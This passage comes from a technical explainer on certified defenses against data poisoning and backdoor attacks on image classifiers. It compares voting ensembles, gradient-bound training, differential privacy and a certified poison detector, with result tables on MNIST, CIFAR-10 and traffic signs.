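The proof holds for any type of classifier and any poison, because it assumes that the attacker fully controls every affected vote. It also works in reverse, so a developer who has only the possibly poisoned training set can use the votes it produces. If "cat" leads by 140 to 60, the clean set would also have produced "cat", as long as the attacker made no more than 39 changes.

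### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table shows how many training images can be added or removed with at least half of the test images provably keeping their correct label.

| Images | Groups | Images per group | Accuracy of one classifier (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Certified changes |
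|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20 | 44.52 | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64 | 55.90 | 4 |

The undefended networks in Lu and colleagues' experiments reached 99.13% on MNIST and 94.95% on CIFAR-10. Voting lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on MNIST and by about 25 on CIFAR-10, although some of that gap may come from the older network design that Levine and Feizi used. Fifty images are enough for a network to learn to recognize the ten digits roughly, but not the ten kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10.

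Using more groups raises the largest possible guarantee, since even a unanimous vote of $k$ classifiers withstands at most $k/2$ changes. But it also leaves fewer images in each group, so the classifiers make more mistakes and the winning class's lead shrinks. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of groups from 50 to 250 lowered the median guarantee from 9 changes to 5. With 1,000 groups, the vote was wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack.

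Laboratory attacks alter many more images than these guarantees cover. A guarantee against nine changes covers four replaced images, while gradient matching at a poison rate of 1% alters 500 images in CIFAR-10. An attack that exceeds the guarantee may still fail, because the proof assumes that every affected classifier votes as the attacker wants.

The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can safely learn features from all the images without their labels, and each classifier then learns only its last layer from the labels in its own group. With 1,000 groups, this version labelled 89.02% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its predictions for at least half of the test images were guaranteed not to change with up to 392 false labels. For traffic signs with 400 groups, the figures were 95.80% and 176. This guarantee does not apply if the images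 may also be poisoned.

### Getting more from the same votes

The proof for separate groups is pessimistic because it assumes that every changed image turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces this pessimism with overlapping groups. The method splits the training set into $kd$ small parts and gives each part to $d$ of $kd$ classifiers. Each classifier still trains on about $1/k$ of the images, and each image still affects $1/k$ of the votes.

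The developer can now look at how the $d$ classifiers that share an image vote. Suppose 32 classifiers share it, of which 20 vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other classes. An attacker who controls all 32 can shorten the lead by 44 votes, two for each of the 20 and one for each of the 4. The older proof would have allowed for 64.

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under the stated number of changes. The attacker may choose different changes for each test image.

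| Method | Classifiers | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Certified accuracy, 10 changes (%) | Certified accuracy, 20 changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, $k = 50$ | 50 | 70.15 | 46.44 | 19.36 |
| Overlapping groups, $k = 50$ | 1,600 | 70.44 | 50.31 | 19.93 |
| Separate groups, $k = 250$ | 250 | 55.84 | 44.31 | 34.01 |
| Overlapping groups, $k = 250$ | 4,000 | 55.90 | 46.52 | 37.56 |

The gain is at most about 4 points here and requires 16 or 32 times as many classifiers. The choice of $k$ matters more. At 20 changes, using 250 separate groups certifies far more images than using 50, although it gives lower ordinary accuracy.

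*Run-Off Election* (2023) uses votes that the simple count wastes. In the example with 250 classifiers, 50 vote for neither "cat" nor "dog". In a second round, every classifier votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. If 40 of those 50 score "cat" higher, the result becomes 180 to 70. The proof has to cover both rounds because an attacker could also try to get a different class into the run-off.

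Other methods train each classifier on a random sample of the images. According to Wang and colleagues, two such methods certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 changes and less than 25% against 20. Their guarantees also have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the developer can only estimate the vote's outcome from a limited number of samples.

### Following the parameters through training

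Voting requires the developer to store and run dozens or thousands of networks. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead analyse the training of a single network in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They compute a lower limit $\theta_L$ and an upper limit $\theta_U$ for each parameter, and no permitted attack can push the parameter outside these limits.

Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. At each training step, the method works out the lowest and highest average gradient, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, that the batch could produce if an attacker had altered up to $n$ of its images and had also interfered with earlier batches. With step size $\alpha$, the new limits are

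$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\Delta_L.$$

After training, a prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of its class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1, the clean batch has 100 images with an average gradient of 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The developer clips every image's gradient to between −1 and 1, so replacing an image can change the sum by at most 2. An attacker who replaces two images can then only bring the average to somewhere between 0.46 and 0.54, so after one step the parameter is between 0.946 and 0.954, a range 0.008 wide. If every step added as much, the range would be 0.8 wide after 100 steps. In practice, it can grow faster because the gradients depend on the parameters, which are already uncertain.

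The limits are valid but often very loose. They are calculated as if an attacker could choose the worst $n$ images separately for each parameter, which no real set of images can achieve. They also allow for $n$ poisoned images in every batch, although an attacker may have only $n$ in total. Useful guarantees therefore tend to require large batches and short training. The analysis usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

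In Sosnin and colleagues' tests on MNIST with false labels, their method never certified more than Levine and Feizi's vote among 3,000 classifiers. They also retrained the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch of 6,000 scans included 3,000 of drusen, a condition the network had not seen before. With about 600 false labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining. With more false labels than that, the method doesn't guarantee that retraining on the new scans improves accuracy.

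Later work extends or tightens these limits. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the removal of training images and to privacy. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers attackers who watch the training and adapt their poison as it proceeds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) finds the worst possible attack exactly by expressing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. It does this only for small linear models, and the result holds for one set of initial parameters and one order of the images.

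### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to hide whether a particular person's record was in a data set. A training method that hides this cannot depend much on any one record, so the same property limits a poisoner. Let $A$ and $B$ be two training sets that differ in one image, and let $M$ be a training method that uses random numbers. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

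$$\mathbb{P}(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{P}(M(B) \in S) + \delta.$$

Suppose $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and networks trained with different random numbers classify a test image as "cat" with probability 70% and "dog" with probability 20%. After $R$ changes to the training set, "cat" still has a probability of at least $0.7e^{-0.1R}$, and "dog" has at most $0.2e^{0.1R}$. "Cat" therefore remains more likely than "dog" for up to six changes. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the same calculation doesn't guarantee that "cat" remains more likely after even one change.

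The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD. At every step it draws a random batch, clips each image's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ need more noise, which tends to lower accuracy. The developer must also train many networks to estimate the probabilities in the example.

A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes such a method only crudely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead finds the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$ and combines these values numerically over all training steps. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this certified more robustness than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD. The same calculation can include random noise that the developer adds to the test image, so it can also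 cover attacks that place a trigger in that image.

### Guarantees that include the trigger

The guarantee from a vote applies to one exact test image. Adding a yellow square to a photograph of a stop sign makes it a different image, with its own vote margin. If that margin is wide enough, training on the clean set would have produced the same label. The label may still be wrong, because a trigger can also mislead classifiers trained on clean data, as Gu and colleagues' yellow square sometimes did.

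A certificate for backdoors must therefore limit the change to the test image as well as the changes to the training set. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) set four limits: the number of poisoned images, how much each may differ from its original, whether its label may change, and how much the test image may change. They train thousands of classifiers, each on a small random sample with random noise added, and let them vote on noisy copies of the test image. A small sample probably contains few poisoned images, and the noise hides small alterations.

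If $s$ images in a sample are poisoned, the attacker's total effect depends on

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2 + \varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma},$$

where $\varepsilon_f$ limits the length of the change to each training image, $\varepsilon_{te}$ limits the change to the test image, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. More noise makes $r$ smaller but also makes the images harder to recognise. A sample of 100 images from a set with 2% poison contains two poisoned images on average, so the noise has much less to hide than if every classifier trained on all the images.

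In a test with two MNIST digits, certified accuracy was still above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images. An older method, which adds noise to the whole training set, certified nothing beyond 0.5%. But both $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$ were only 1, the length of a trigger that turns one black pixel white. The white 3-by-3-pixel square in Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor has length 3 on a black background. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, limiting changes to length 1 strengthened the guarantee substantially, but limiting them to length 2 gave almost the same guarantee as no limit.

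### A certificate for detecting poison

Lin and colleagues, who found that class imbalance strengthens backdoors, also propose RPP, a detector with a certificate. Because RPP is a filter, the certificate covers whether it flags a poisoned image but not the predictions of a classifier trained on the remaining images.

RPP first trains a preliminary network on the suspect set. It then adds random noise to each image several times. The image's score is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the repetitions. A trigger usually keeps working under noise, so poisoned images should have low scores. The developer also scores a set of images known to be clean, for example 100 of them, and sets the threshold near the 5th percentile of their scores. RPP flags every suspect image that scores at or below the threshold. It scores images one at a time, so it relies less on class-wide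 statistics, which are unreliable for small classes.

Lin and colleagues' theorem states that RPP is certain to flag an image if its trigger $v$ satisfies

$$\|v\| \ge \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the attacker's label for the triggered image, and $q$ is an upper limit on how often the network gives that label to noisy copies without the trigger. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score. The theorem also assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's label.

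Lin and colleagues report a threshold $\zeta$ of roughly 0.5 for balanced data and roughly 0.001 for an imbalance ratio of 200. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.1$, a $\zeta$ of 0.5 gives a minimum trigger length of 1.26 and a $\zeta$ of 0.001 gives 3.57, so the certificate can become much weaker as imbalance grows.

A more basic problem is that the developer cannot observe $\zeta$, so Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold in its place. This makes the certificate largely circular, because if a triggered image's score is known to be at or below the threshold, RPP flags the image by definition, whatever the length of its trigger.

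A second theorem limits the false alarm rate to $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate and $n$ is the number of clean images used to set the threshold. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $n = 100$, the limit is about 6%. In tests on CIFAR-10, RPP flagged 90.4% to 99.9% of images poisoned with a BadNets trigger, but also 5.9% to 29.6% of the clean ones. The theorem requires the $n$ clean images to be drawn in the same way as the images under inspection. One likely reason for the extra false alarms is that the preliminary network has trained on the images under inspection but not on the $n$ clean images, so its predictions for the inspected images are probably more stable under noise.

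RPP is still useful as a practical filter. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it found all the BadNets images in CIFAR-10, while spectral signatures found 29.7% and activation clustering 39.2%. Against an attacker who used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the images to compensate, its detection rate fell from 99.7% on balanced data to 46.5% at a ratio of 200.

### Rare images and very large collections

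A method that limits the influence of a few poisoned images also limits the influence of a few clean ones. If a collection with 39 photographs of a rare bird is divided into 250 groups, with one classifier trained on each, at most 39 classifiers train on the bird. The remaining classifiers, at least 211 of them, will probably outvote those. Accuracy can also fall on ordinary classes. With 100 groups, each traffic-sign classifier trains on only about nine examples of an average sign, and the accuracy of the vote drops to 55.90%.

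For collections from the open web, the guarantees would have to cover many more changes. The 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced in their copy of LAION-400M count as 2,000 changes, since each replacement is a removal and an addition. Withstanding that many would take at least 4,000 classifiers, even if their vote were unanimous. Each would be trained on about 100,000 captioned images, a thirtieth of the much smaller CC-3M. An attacker could control about 41,000 images for $60 a year, and withstanding their replacement would take at least 164,000 classifiers, each trained on about 2,500 images.
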